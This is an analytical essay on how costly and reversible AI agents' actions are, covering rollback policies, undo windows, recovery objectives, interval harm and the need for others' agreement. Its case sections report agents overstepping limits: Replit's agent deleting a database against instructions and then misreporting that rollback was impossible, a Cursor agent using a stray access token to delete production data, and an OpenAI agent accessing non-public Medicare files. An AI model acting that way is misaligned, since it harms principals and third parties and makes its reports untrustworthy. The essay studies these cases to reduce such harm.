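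They also derive a minimum from the reversibility ratio, the share of a task's tools that change nothing or have an exact inverse. They claim that if the ratio is ρ, a run of *n* steps will include on average at least (1 − ρ)*n* actions with unavoidable costs. This would follow if agents used all their tools equally often, but they don't. In the paper's own test scenarios, the first eight steps are always searches, drafts and similar actions. With a ratio of 0.25, the formula predicts an average of at least six costly actions among those eight steps, but there are none.

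### Rolling back to the earliest conflict

To keep the avoidable part of the cost low, Zhai and colleagues propose a simple rule:

1. The agent goes through its compensable and irreversible actions in order. For each one, a language model judges whether it is compatible with the new instructions. The search stops at the first that isn't.
2. The agent undoes that action and everything it did afterwards, using an exact inverse where one exists and compensation where one doesn't. Irreversible actions go to a separate fallback procedure.
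3. The agent cuts its record of the conversation back to just before the conflict and makes a new plan.

The proof that this return point has the lowest cost assumes that only compensable and irreversible actions can conflict with the new request, and that neither the cost of compensation nor the cost of waste falls as the agent goes further back. Under these assumptions, returning to a later point would leave a conflict in place, and returning to an earlier one could not reduce the cost. The proof treats earlier points as strictly more costly, but the assumptions allow ties, so the rule finds a lowest-cost point, though there may be others.

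The first assumption fails in ordinary cases. Suppose an agent drafts a Berlin itinerary, books a flight there, renews the principal's annual travel insurance and books a Berlin hotel. The principal then moves the trip to Vienna. The draft conflicts with the new plan, but the search skips it because the agent can reverse it exactly. Zhai and colleagues consider the assumption a reasonable approximation because the model can redo its reasoning from what remains. That will often be true, provided the agent notices that the draft is out of date.

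The assumption about compensation fails when cancelling several things together earns a discount. An agent might book a package, starting with a hotel that suits the new plan and then adding a flight that doesn't. If cancelling the whole package is free but cancelling only the flight costs €80, going back further and undoing both bookings is cheaper. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge this exception and report that it doesn't arise with the tools in their benchmark.

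A more serious limit is that the rule compares only points in time. In the Vienna example, the earliest conflict is the flight, so the agent also cancels the travel insurance, even though it is just as useful in Vienna. Cancelling only the flight and the hotel would cost less. *REVISE* tracks how steps depend on each other, so it can keep later steps like the insurance.

The adaptation cost also has no term for what the agent does next. If the agent cancels a hotel room that it still needs and the price has since risen, neither term includes the extra money. The formula treats work that the agent must repeat the same as work that nobody needs any more, although only the repeated work will add further costs.

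### StreamBench

Zhai and colleagues tested the rule on StreamBench, their set of three simulated tasks: planning an event, arranging a trip, and writing and publishing a report. Each takes 12 to 15 steps. They varied the reversibility ratio from 0.25 to 1 and used five kinds of revision, such as a new budget limit or a switch from an indoor dinner to an outdoor barbecue. The main experiment had 1,008 runs with the model DeepSeek-V3, or 144 for each of seven policies. A separate copy of the model scored each result from 1 to 5. Five of the policies give the clearest comparison:

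| Policy | Quality | Wasted steps | Undo actions | Tokens (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Know the revised request from the start | 3.79 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 77.1 |
| Roll back to the earliest conflict | 3.07 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 136.8 |
| Undo everything and restart | 3.17 | 11.41 | 3.44 | 116.6 |
| Continue under the new request, undo nothing | 2.78 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 137.0 |
| Ignore the revision | 1.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 110.0 |

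On average, a full restart wasted 14.6 times as many steps per run as rolling back to the earliest conflict. The difference in quality was not statistically significant. On a slightly larger set of runs, the 95% confidence interval for rolling back ran from 0.27 points worse than a full restart to 0.05 points better, so a small loss of quality is quite possible.

The result for quality was weaker with another model, Claude Haiku 4.5. In 60 runs per policy, rollback scored 2.07, a full restart scored 2.48, and ignoring the revision scored 2.08. Zhai and colleagues attribute this to less capable models struggling to make a new plan after a compensation.

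The 14.6 depends heavily on the test's design. The revision always arrived immediately after the agent's first compensable or irreversible action, and always contradicted that action. The earliest conflict was therefore also the latest step, so the rule discarded only that step, while a full restart also discarded the eight before it. A further experiment used a scripted stand-in for the language model and varied the timing. A full restart wasted about 11 times as many steps as rollback when the revision came right after the first such action, but only about 3.7 times as many when it came after all of them.

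The paper defines wasted steps as those the agent took before the revision and later discarded. In its worked example, a full restart discarded nine such steps, but the paper reports 17. The metric seems to include some steps taken after the revision, which would inflate the ratio.

Wasted steps are a poor measure of reversal cost, because a repeated search counts as much as a repeated draft and the simulated airlines charge no fees. Rollback needed 4.4 times fewer undo actions than a restart, a much smaller advantage than 14.6 times. It also used 17% more tokens, although the token counts include scoring the results. The agent had taken only one compensable or irreversible action when the revision arrived, so most of the restart's additional undo actions were probably deletions of drafts, which cost almost nothing. With real bookings, both policies would have had to cancel the same booking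 and pay the same €80.

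## How long a reversal takes and how long it stays possible

The cost of a reversal depends on when somebody asks for it. A principal may pay €80 to cancel a flight on Monday but lose the whole fare by waiting until Friday. The outcome depends on two periods. The time to restore, T, runs from the agent's action until the reversal is complete. The undo window is the period during which the reversal remains available on stated terms. A phrase like "one-minute undo" could mean either that the reversal takes a minute or that the user has only a minute to ask for it.

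T has four parts:

- Noticing, until somebody realises that something is wrong.
- Deciding, until the principal settles on reversing the action and how to do it.
- Obtaining access, until someone with the right password or permission is at work on it.
- Carrying out the reversal.

In many cases the principal only has to request the reversal before the window closes, and the refund can arrive a week later. The first three parts together must then fit within the window. If the reversal must be complete before the window closes, all four parts together must fit.

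Suppose the agent books the $900 hotel room from the earlier example for the wrong Monday. The principal can cancel it for $20 until the evening before arrival. (The times in this example are invented.)

| Time | Event | Hours since booking |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 17:00 | The agent books the room | 0 |
| Sunday 16:00 | The principal reads the confirmation and notices the date | 47 |
| Sunday 16:30 | A colleague confirms that the date is wrong | 47.5 |
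| Sunday 18:00 | The $20 cancellation offer ends | 49 |
| Sunday 18:30 | An assistant finds the password for the booking site | 49.5 |

Cancelling takes one minute, but the principal is half an hour too late, so a faster cancel button wouldn't have helped. Having the password to hand would have saved two hours, and reading the confirmation on Friday would have saved almost two days. The agent could have made both more likely by sending a message on Friday with the date, the deadline and the account it had used.

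### Mistakes that nobody notices

Noticing can take longer than the other three parts combined. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* (2026) dates the access to 18 June. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the Australian authorities on 10 September, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal* (2026).

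OpenAI therefore took between 44 and 74 days to notice the access, and the Australian government learned of it after 84 days. If the agent had instead deleted something with a 30-day recovery period, the period would have ended on 18 July, at least two weeks before OpenAI noticed. If only the owner of a system can reverse a change, it makes little difference that the agent's operator finds out earlier, unless the operator tells the owner.

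We can't tell from one incident how long incidents usually go unnoticed. OpenAI found this one during a broader review of its agents' activity, which it had begun partly because of a separate incident in July. Without that review, the delay might have been even longer.

### Undo windows in everyday products

Undo windows range from seconds to months. Gmail lets a user take back an email for 5, 10, 20 or 30 seconds after pressing "Send", depending on the user's settings, because it waits that long before sending the message. This helps a person who spots a wrong address at once. If an agent sends the email at night while nobody is watching, the delay helps only if another program checks the message in time.

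Google's cloud storage service offers soft deletion, which keeps deleted files recoverable for seven days by default. Customers can extend this to 90 days or turn it off. Google charges for storing the deleted files, so a longer window costs more even if nobody restores anything. People would notice most mistakes in a folder they use every day well within seven days, but that is probably too short for a folder that the accounts department opens once a quarter.

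### A deleted domain name

The cost of reversing an action can change in steps, as it does after the deletion of a domain name, the address of a website. Suppose an agent is tidying up accounts for a company and deletes a domain name that the company has owned for years. The registrar, the firm through which the company registered the name, passes the deletion to the registry, which keeps the central record of all names with the same ending.

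The name then enters what ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the domain name system, calls the Redemption Grace Period. The registry keeps the name on hold for 30 days. The website and any email at that address stop working, but the company can ask its registrar to restore the name. The name then spends five days in "pending delete", according to *Grace Periods Explained*, a guide from the registry operator Identity Digital. *How the Pending Delete period works*, a help page from the registrar Name.com, gives 5 to 10 days for this stage. The previous owner can't recover the name during it. After that, anyone can register the name, including backorder services, which try to claim names for waiting customers as soon as they become free. The periods can also vary with the name's ending.

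Registrars set their own restoration fees and must display them on their websites under ICANN's *Advisory Concerning Posting of Registrar Fees for Restoring Deleted Domain Names*. The prices below are invented and exclude labour.

| Days since deletion | What the company can do | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 30 | Have the registrar restore the name | €100 |
| 30 to 35 | Wait | None available |
| After 35, if the name is still free | Register it again | €15 |
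| After 35, if somebody else has registered it | Try to buy it | €3,000, if the new owner will sell |

The price of getting the name back is the same on day 2 as on day 29. On day 31 the company can't recover it at any price, and from day 35 it might pay less than before or far more. If there is a 40% chance that the name is still free, and any new owner would sell for €3,000, the expected cost after release is

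0.4 × €15 + 0.6 × €3,000 = €1,806.

If the company has a 90% chance of noticing within the first 30 days, and otherwise notices after the release, the expected cost at the moment of deletion is 0.9 × €100 + 0.1 × €1,806, or about €271. Two thirds of this comes from the 10% chance of noticing late. Halving that chance to 5% would save about €85, nearly as much as the €90 saved by abolishing the restoration fee.

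The chance of noticing the mistake depends on what the company uses the name for. If its main website goes down, customers will probably complain within hours, but a spare name bought only to keep others from using it could be gone for a year before anyone notices. ICANN relies on this kind of signal when a name expires. Its *5 Things every Domain Name Registrant should know* explains that registrars must interrupt the service for up to eight days before deleting an expired name, as a last way of alerting the owner. The interruption makes the mistake easier to notice, but it also causes harm that accumulates until the service is back.

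The window also depends on facts that an agent might not check. If the company registered the name less than five days ago, deleting it releases it immediately, with no redemption period in which to undo a mistaken deletion. The registry credits the registrar with the registration fee, so reversing a mistaken registration in those five days is cheap, at least for the registrar. According to an ICANN archive page on the redemption period, new names are excluded because someone could otherwise register millions of them, delete them all within five days for a full refund, and hold a free, exclusive 35-day option on them.

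*Restoring a Deleted Domain Name from the Redemption Grace Period*, a help page from the registrar platform MyOrderBox, lists backorders as another exception. A name deleted on that platform skips the redemption period if it has a backorder. An agent could therefore be unable to tell whether a deletion leaves the company 30 days to restore the name or no time at all.

### Recovery time and recovery point objectives

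Companies that plan for computer failures already set time targets for recovery. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines the two standard ones in its contingency planning guidance. The recovery time objective (RTO) is how long a system can be in recovery before the organisation's work suffers unacceptably. The recovery point objective (RPO) is the point in time to which the organisation must be able to recover its data. In practice, companies usually state the RPO as the maximum amount of recent data they can accept losing, such as 24 hours' worth, and it largely determines how often they make backups.

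Both targets work well for a crash, which people notice quickly, but an agent's mistake may not interrupt anything and so may go unnoticed. Suppose a company has an RTO of four hours and an RPO of 24 hours. It backs up its database every night at 02:00 and keeps each backup for 14 days. At 10:00 on 1 March, an agent enters wrong prices for several products, and a customer complains on 20 March.

The company could meet its recovery time objective (RTO) by restoring a backup within three hours of the complaint, even though the prices had been wrong for 19 days. The RTO doesn't include the time before recovery begins or show whether an outside party's deadline has passed in the meantime.

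The RPO limits only the age of the newest backup, but reversing a mistake that went unnoticed for weeks requires an older one. The company has met its RPO, since its newest backup is never more than a day old. But the last backup with the right prices, from 02:00 on 1 March, expired on 15 March, and every remaining copy contains the mistake. The company needs to keep backups for longer than it typically takes to notice a mistake, decide what to do and get access.

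Even if somebody had found the wrong prices at 16:00 the same day, restoring the morning's backup would have discarded 14 hours of everyone's work while meeting both targets. The loss is acceptable under the RPO, although the company may need to correct only a few prices. Neither target covers effects outside the database, such as invoices customers have already received.

### Discounting a state by the steps needed to reach it

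Relative reachability was an early attempt to put time into a formal measure of reversibility. In the version described earlier, R(*x*; *y*), the agent's best chance of getting from state *x* to state *y*, was the same whether that took one step or a million. Krakovna and colleagues also give a version that discounts for delay:

R(*x*; *y*) = max E[γ^*N*],

where *N* is the number of steps it takes to reach *y*, γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, E is the expected value, and the maximum is over everything the agent could do. If the agent never reaches *y*, γ^*N* counts as zero. Their experiments used a discount factor of 0.99.

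| Steps needed to reach the state | Reachability at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.90 |
| 69 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.37 |
| Never reached | 0 |

An action that leaves a state reachable in ten steps adds much less to the penalty than one that makes the state unreachable. Without the discount, the first action would add nothing.

This gives a scale, but it combines delay and uncertainty in one number. A 50% chance of returning in ten steps has a reachability of 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.45, the same as a certain return in 79 steps. A principal with a deadline in 20 steps would much prefer the first, while one who could wait but couldn't accept losing the file would prefer the second.

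The measure also assumes the best possible course of action, so it leaves out the time it takes someone to notice that the action needs reversing. If an agent moves a file to the bin and can restore it in one step, the reachability is 0.99, even if nobody will miss the file for a month. Adding the expected delay to *N* could correct for this. At one step per day, 30 days before anyone notices and one day to restore the file would give 0.99³¹, or about 0.73. But if the bin empties after two weeks, the right value is zero, so a realistic model also has to include the deadline.

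Discounting can create bad incentives too. In the vase world described earlier, taking the vase off the belt is reversible, so the undiscounted measure gives no penalty, because it counts only losses of reachability, and the agent leaves the vase off the belt. With the discount, the agent receives a small penalty for as long as the world differs from what would have happened if it had done nothing, so it puts the vase back. Krakovna and colleagues prevented this by comparing each state with the one that would have followed if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent is then penalized for the rescue only once and gains nothing by undoing it.

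The paper acknowledges that the discounted measure counts time but not other costs. If returning to a state takes one step and an €80 fee, its reachability is still 0.99. The paper suggests adding a term for such costs and giving more weight to states that people value more. The exact measure also compares every pair of states, and a world with just 1,000 states has a million ordered pairs.

Turner and colleagues later developed another graded measure, attainable utility, from the first version of relative reachability. It replaces states with a set of possible goals and averages how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve each one. Delay still matters because later rewards count for less. Both measures did well in grid worlds designed to expose bad incentives when Krakovna and colleagues compared each state with the result of skipping the latest action.

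*POLAR* (2026), a system for agents that call tools, also grades reversibility, but it derives the score from a map of typed relations between things rather than from a count of steps. It is meant to let people inspect an action's cost and possible side effects at the time of the decision. Mapping relations is more practical for office work than listing every state, though the score depends on how well the map describes the office.

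### A validity window for compensation

Some recent designs for agents include a deadline explicitly. Chang and Geng (2026), in *Mnemosyne*, describe a system that checks every action a language model proposes against fixed rules before recording it as done. When something goes wrong, the system chooses among three responses:

1. If an exact inverse exists, it applies the inverse.
2. If no inverse exists, but a further action can restore the conditions that the rules protect "within a validity window", it compensates.
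3. If neither is possible, or local repair has run out of options, it blocks the change or refers the matter to a person.

The important addition in *Mnemosyne* is the time window. Zhai and colleagues define a compensable action without a time limit, so deleting the company's domain name would presumably qualify because the registrar can restore it for a fee. In *Mnemosyne*, the same deletion would stop being compensable through the registrar after 30 days, and the system would have to refer it to a person.

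This works only if the system knows when the window closes. Chang and Geng don't specify how long any window lasts, so whoever deploys the system has to. Their specification includes a deadline profile, which is a reusable set of rules that requires a trusted clock, the deadline or validity window, a definition of what happens at a timeout, and a policy for late events. The late-event policy matters in ordinary cases, such as when a registrar receives a restoration request on day 30 and confirms it on day 31. The system needs a rule for whether to treat the name as recovered in the meantime.

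Deadlines can also move after the agent has made its plan. Chang and Geng give the example of a route planned for a 17:00 deadline when the latest information puts the deadline at 11:00. Their system rejects the plan because its assumptions are out of date. The same check would help if the hotel moved its cancellation deadline earlier, provided somebody told the system.

The version Chang and Geng released does not implement the deadline profile, and their experiments did not cover timeouts or late confirmations. So there is no evidence yet on how the system would behave if a window closed during a reversal.

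## Harm before the reversal and loss that remains after it

A principal can reverse an action well within the undo window and still find that the mistake has done harm in the meantime. Interval harm, H, is all the harm done between the action and the completed reversal. If *h*(*t*) is the rate of harm at time *t*, for example in euros per hour, and T is the time to restore, then

H = ∫₀ᵀ *h*(*t*) d*t*.

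In words, H adds up the harm from every hour until the reversal is complete.

### Constant, front-loaded and accelerating harm

Suppose an agent makes three mistakes (the figures are invented). It switches off a shop's booking page, which costs the shop €50 for every hour the page is down. It emails customers a false warning that thieves have their card details. Most of the harm comes early, as people read the email, cancel their cards and ring the company, and the rate of harm halves every hour. The agent also enters the wrong size for a part in a product record. This does little harm at first, but the rate of harm keeps rising as more colleagues use the figure in drawings and orders.

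| Mistake | H after T hours | 1 hour | 4 hours | 8 hours | 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booking page down (constant) | 50T | €50 | €200 | €400 | €1,200 |
| False warning (front-loaded) | 400(1 − 2⁻ᵀ) | €200 | €375 | €398 | €400 |
| Wrong part size (accelerating) | 6.25T² | €6 | €100 | €400 | €3,600 |

After eight hours, each mistake has done about €400 of harm. Reversing it after four hours instead would save €200 for the booking page, €300 for the part size, but only €23 for the false warning. In general, a short extra delay adds harm at the rate it is building up at that moment. A quicker correction therefore does little good once most customers have read the warning, and the company would gain more by checking such messages before they go out. The part-size mistake does the most damage in the last few hours, so regular checks of the record are worth paying for even if they don't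 catch a mistake at once.

Harm can also come in steps. A hotel booking for the wrong date may not harm the principal until the evening the guest arrives and has no room.

### When one is large and the other is nil

Residual loss, R, is the loss that remains after the reversal is complete. Some losses, such as an unrefunded late fee, could seem to belong to both H and R. To avoid counting them twice, we can assign each loss to the period when it occurs. A late fee charged before the reversal then counts toward H, and extra rent a family pays afterwards counts toward R.

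The harm before a reversal (H) can be large even when no loss remains after it (R = 0). If the booking page is down for a day, the shop loses €1,200, but it loses nothing more once it has restored the page exactly and the customers have come back.

R can also be large when H is zero. Suppose an agent overwrites a laboratory's measurements of a storm at 22:00, and a technician restores the 18:00 backup at 23:00. Nobody needed the files that evening, so their temporary loss did no harm. But the measurements from 18:00 to 22:00 are gone, and the laboratory can't repeat them because the storm has passed.

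### A suspended benefit repaid in full

It is harder to judge a reversal that leaves the record perfect but comes too late for the person it concerns. Suppose an agent at a benefits office wrongly suspends a family's monthly housing payment of £600, due on 1 March, and the family can't pay its rent on 3 March. On 31 March the office discovers the mistake, reinstates the claim and pays the £600. This takes a clerk ten minutes, and the family's payment account is exactly where it would have been. (This case is also invented.)

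During March, the family paid a £30 late fee and £20 in overdraft interest, so the harm before the reversal, H, is at least £50. If the landlord then refuses to renew the lease because of the missed rent, and moving costs the family £900, the remaining loss, R, is at least £900. The office could refund the £50 if somebody asked the family about the charges, but no payment would oblige the landlord to renew the lease.

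The family would have lost almost nothing if the office had corrected the mistake on 2 March, or if the family had had £600 in savings. The office's records would look much the same in all these cases, so the office can't estimate H from them alone.

The agent's principal, the office, loses only ten minutes of a clerk's time. H and R therefore have to include losses to people other than the principal.

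In 2025, the UK tax authority, HMRC, wrongly suspended thousands of Child Benefit payments after using data matching rather than an AI agent to find claimants who had left the country. It compared benefit records with travel data and wrongly flagged some residents who had only taken short trips abroad. HMRC suspended 23,794 claims and by April 2026 had confirmed 59% of them, or about 14,000, as eligible, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud*.

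HMRC could not give the auditors an average time for reinstating payments, so we can't calculate the interval harm for a typical family. Many families probably waited for weeks or months. In November, HMRC told a parliamentary committee that it had restored more than 3,600 claims, and by January the number was 17,000 (PublicTechnology, *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle*, 2026). The January figure is higher than the number confirmed as eligible by April, perhaps because HMRC restored some payments before it had finished checking.

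Families also spent time trying to get their money back. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) reports that HMRC handled over 22,500 calls from claimants between August and February, nearly one for every suspended claim. It also gives HMRC's estimate that the scheme returned £14 for every £1 invested. Such estimates normally compare the money saved with the department's spending, which would leave out claimants' overdraft fees and hours on the phone.

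The Detail's *HMRC ‘urgently reviewing’ flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK* (2025) reported that an HMRC spokesperson promised to reinstate payments and "ensure no one is left out of pocket". If HMRC only repaid the missed payments, any families who had borrowed money or paid late fees in the meantime would still be out of pocket.

### Two deleted databases

In two well-known cases, an AI agent deleted a live database and the data was later restored, but the harm done before the restoration differed greatly between the two.

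The first happened in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's AI agent. The agent deleted the app's live database even though he had told it to change nothing. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database called it a catastrophic failure* (2025).

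The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which would return the app to an earlier saved state, was impossible. He tried one anyway and it worked. LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) reproduces his posts about the deletion and the successful rollback, both dated 18 July, so the data was probably missing for a day or less. IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* (2026) reports a Replit spokesperson's explanation that the agent had "hallucinated" the claim that a rollback was impossible, and that Replit now makes sure the agent searches the company's documentation.

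Lemkin may have had some residual loss, because a Replit rollback discards every change made after the saved state, including the user's own edits, according to documentation quoted in The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* (2025). The agent's false claim could have caused a far greater loss. It "nearly prevented data recovery", according to SaaStr's *Replit’s new release address most of the challenges we hit vibe coding*. If Lemkin had believed it, he would have suffered the whole loss, M, even though the rollback worked.

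The second case happened on Friday, 24 April 2026, at PocketOS, a small company that makes software car rental firms use to manage reservations and customers. Its founder, Jer Crane, described it the next day in a post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. An agent in the programming tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a test version of the software when it ran into a login problem. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. According to Crane, the volume held the live database and its backups, and the deletion took nine seconds.

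The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect their cars and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. The payment company was still billing newer customers whose accounts were missing from the restored database, and he expected this to take weeks to sort out. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

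On 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, "apparently in full" according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). The deletion had also made the customer's ordinary backups look unavailable. Railway employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab explained in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company keeps off-site copies in case of disasters such as the loss of a data centre.

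| | Replit, July 2025 | Cursor, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Data deleted | Records on about 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies | Rental firms' reservations and customer records, with the backups |
| Who bore the harm | Mainly Lemkin | PocketOS, the rental firms and their customers |
| Time without the data | Probably a day or less | About three days |
| Interval harm | Lost working time | A Saturday without recent bookings, and emergency work to rebuild them |
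| Residual loss | Any work since the saved state | No lost data, according to Railway |

Both sides had reasons to slant their accounts of the second case. Crane was angry and wrote before the recovery, while Railway has an interest in reporting that the recovery was complete. But they agree on the main facts, and Crane himself announced the recovery.

The two reversals restored the data about equally well, but the second came much too late for the rental firms. Much of the harm to them probably happened on the Saturday, when customers arrived, so a recovery on Friday evening could have prevented most of it.

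The firms thought their original bookings were gone, so they rebuilt three months of them, which added to the harm before the reversal. The recovery then made most of that work unnecessary, though any new bookings from the weekend would still have had to be merged with the recovered database.

PocketOS had little way of knowing that its data could be recovered. Eleven days earlier, another customer had asked Railway to recover a volume deleted with the same command. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) on Railway's forum, an employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. Customers who deleted a volume from Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, and Railway has since extended this window to the command the agent used. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes of the deletion, so with such a window he could probably have undone it that afternoon, and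 H would have been close to zero.

### Harms that never count as easily reversible

Under Article 7 of the EU AI Act, certain harms never count as easy to reverse, however quickly somebody corrects the record. The article lists what the European Commission must consider before it adds a use of AI to the Act's high-risk list. One criterion is how easily people can correct or reverse an AI system's outcome with the available technical means. But outcomes that harm health, safety or fundamental rights "shall not be considered to be easily corrigible or reversible", as reproduced on myctrl.tools' *Article 7.2(i)*.

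The clause treats such outcomes as not easily reversible rather than irreversible, and it covers categories of use, not single actions. A company could still apply the same rule to its agents. The suspended housing payment would then count as hard to reverse, even though the clerk needs only ten minutes to restore it.

Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which are not legally binding, companies should judge the severity of a human rights impact by its "scale, scope and irremediable character", as quoted in Shift's *Pillar 2*. Scale is how grave the impact is, and scope is how many people it affects. The United Nations' *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), a guide to the principles, defines irremediability as any limits on the ability to restore those affected to a situation at least equivalent to their earlier one. Money matters only to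 the extent that it can help restore them. Irremediability is a matter of degree, since the UN Guiding Principles Reporting Framework's *Severe Human Rights Impact* describes it as the "ease or otherwise" of restoring people.

The UN test therefore applies to the person's situation rather than the office's records. If the fee and the interest were all the family lost, the £600 plus £50 and an apology might restore it to an equivalent position. The same payment would not be enough if the family had lost its home.

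A strict rule like the one in the AI Act makes sense because the organisation that runs a system can see its own records but usually not the harm done to others, and it benefits from calling a reversal complete. HMRC, for example, could count its savings but not how long families had waited. If a rule doesn't depend on the organisation's own estimate of H or R, the organisation can't grade a dangerous action as safe by leaving out what it can't see.

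The objection is that the rule merges severity with reversibility. Suppose an agent at a pharmacy wrongly blocks a patient's painkillers, and the patient is in pain for an hour before a pharmacist corrects the error. The agent also blocks another patient's heart medication for a month, and that patient has a heart attack. Both errors harm health, so the rule treats both as hard to reverse, although the first patient recovers fully as soon as the medicine arrives. If the pharmacy cuts its average correction time from a week to an hour, its patients are much better off, but its reversibility grade stays the same. A typo in a public post is irreversible once thousands of people have read it, but it does little harm.

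A defender of the rule could reply that correcting the decision stops further harm but can't give the first patient back an hour without pain. This is true, but it concerns interval harm, and the size of that harm still matters. The UN principles handle this better because they keep irremediability separate from scale and scope. The guide notes that graver or more widespread impacts are often harder to remedy, which is a reason to expect the three to occur together but not to treat them as the same. Even so, an impact can count as severe on any one of the three, so a company can't tell from the word "severe" alone whether it can repair the harm.

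A company can avoid the problem by estimating H and R for everyone affected, recording the kind of harm separately, and still requiring a person's approval whenever health, safety or rights are at stake. It could then recognise improvements that wouldn't show up under a flat rule. For example, HMRC now contacts families and gives them a month to confirm that they live in the UK before it suspends payments, according to The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit*. The cost of reversing a wrongful suspension is presumably unchanged, but a family that replies in time never misses a payment. The change helps families less if they don't see the letter. In January 2026, HMRC still had 5,600 open cases from the first rollout in which claimants had not responded, and it had concluded that they had left the country.

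## Reversals that need another party's agreement

PocketOS couldn't restore its deleted database by itself, so it had to wait for Railway. Many reversals depend on somebody else. The principal may have complete, partial or no control over a reversal.

| Who decides | Everyday agent action | What the principal can do |
|---|---|---|
| The principal alone | The agent overwrites an expense report | Restore the old version from the document's history |
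| The principal, by right, until a deadline | The agent books a hotel room with free cancellation | Cancel under the terms of the booking |
| A platform, at its discretion | The agent closes the principal's account on a social network | Ask the support staff to reopen it |
| A recipient, who may refuse | The agent pays the wrong supplier | Ask for the money back |
| Nobody the principal can find or compel | The agent posts a client's home address in public | Delete the post, but not the copies strangers have made |

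Only the top row clearly meets Waghmare and Sufi's condition that nobody else has to step in. This condition can be hard to apply. When Sufi reviewed the draft labels for a sample of tools, some disagreements were about who could perform the recovery. For example, an employee may have to ask an administrator to reopen a closed account. The administrator is someone else if the principal is the employee, but not if the principal is the whole company.

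An action can also move down the table as time passes. After the hotel's deadline, for example, a booking can be cancelled for free only if the manager agrees.

Rubrik sells software that can undo agents' changes to files, databases and code. Devvret Rishi, a manager at the company, told IT Brew that bank transfers and actions "outside of your four walls of control" are harder to undo.

### What lowers the probability of agreement

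The probability of agreement, *q*, is the chance that every outside party needed for the reversal will cooperate in time. If a supplier is willing to return a payment but reads the request only after the principal has run out of cash, that counts as a refusal.

Recipients are less likely to agree to a reversal if they have spent the money and have nothing to return, or if they have relied on a message from the agent. For example, if an agent wrongly confirms an order and the supplier buys materials for it, cancelling would leave the supplier with a loss, so it will probably want compensation first. Recipients may also gain by refusing, as when a seller has sold an agent an overpriced laptop. A seller who could resell the laptop for more will readily cancel.

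Agreement is also less likely when many people must all give it. Suppose an agent moves a board meeting to the wrong week, and moving it back requires all five directors to be free. If each independently agrees with a probability of 90%, then

*q* = 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59.

For *q* to reach 90%, each director would need about a 98% chance of agreeing. But people's decisions are often related. If the original date has turned out to be a public holiday, all five may refuse for the same reason. If the directors always decided alike, *q* would be 90% rather than 59%.

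The probabilities multiply only when one refusal defeats the whole reversal. If an agent sends $2,000 to each of five wrong people, the principal can recover each payment separately. The chance of getting everything back is still 59%, but on average the principal would recover 90% of the money.

### A mistaken $10,000 transfer

Suppose an agent pays $10,000 to the wrong supplier (the figures are invented). There is a 60% chance that the supplier will return all of it, and otherwise it returns nothing. Tracing the payment and asking for it back costs $100 in staff time either way.

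| Supplier's response | Probability | Loss | Probability × loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the money | 0.6 | $100 | $60 |
| Refuses | 0.4 | $10,100 | $4,040 |
| Expected loss | | | $4,100 |

The principal will lose either $100 or $10,100 on this transfer; $4,100 is the average. The average is useful for a company whose agents make many payments, but a small business that would go bankrupt without the $10,000 should give more weight to the 40% chance of losing it.

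Nearly all of the expected loss comes from the chance of refusal. Halving the handling cost would save $50, while raising *q* from 0.6 to 0.7 would save $1,000. If the supplier is likely to spend the money within days, phoning immediately would reduce the expected loss much more than making the claims process cheaper.

Asking for the money back costs $100 and could recover $10,000, so it is worth doing whenever *q* is above 1%. A principal will therefore attempt almost every such reversal, and a log that records only attempts would make these payments look easier to reverse than they are. Recording the outcomes would let the company estimate *q*, although it will have few outcomes to learn from if it rarely makes mistakes.

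### Cancelling a bank payment

The law can make agreement more likely or remove the need for it. In the United States, Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that states adopt, covers many bank transfers. New York's version of section 4A-211 appears in the New York State Senate's *Cancellation and Amendment of Payment Order* (2025). Under this rule, the customer's power to cancel shrinks as the payment moves along:

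1. Before the customer's bank accepts the payment order, the customer can cancel it by notifying the bank in time for it to act.
2. After the bank accepts the order, cancellation works only if the bank agrees or a rule of the payment system allows it without the bank's agreement. If the bank has already sent an order of its own to the next bank, it must cancel that order too.
3. After the payee's bank accepts the order, even that bank's agreement is not enough. The order must also have been unauthorised, or the sender must have made one of three mistakes: paying twice, paying somebody with no right to the payment, or paying too much.

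If the payee's bank cancels, it can recover from the payee any money it has already paid out, but only as far as the law on mistaken payments allows. Reversing a single transfer can therefore start as the principal's right, then depend on a bank's discretion, and finally on a payee who may fight the claim in court.

The $10,000 transfer should qualify for cancellation even at the last stage, because the agent paid a supplier that had no right to the money. If the agent had instead paid a genuine invoice on its due date, when the principal wanted to keep the cash for another week, the payment would probably fit none of the three mistakes, because the supplier would have had a right to the money.

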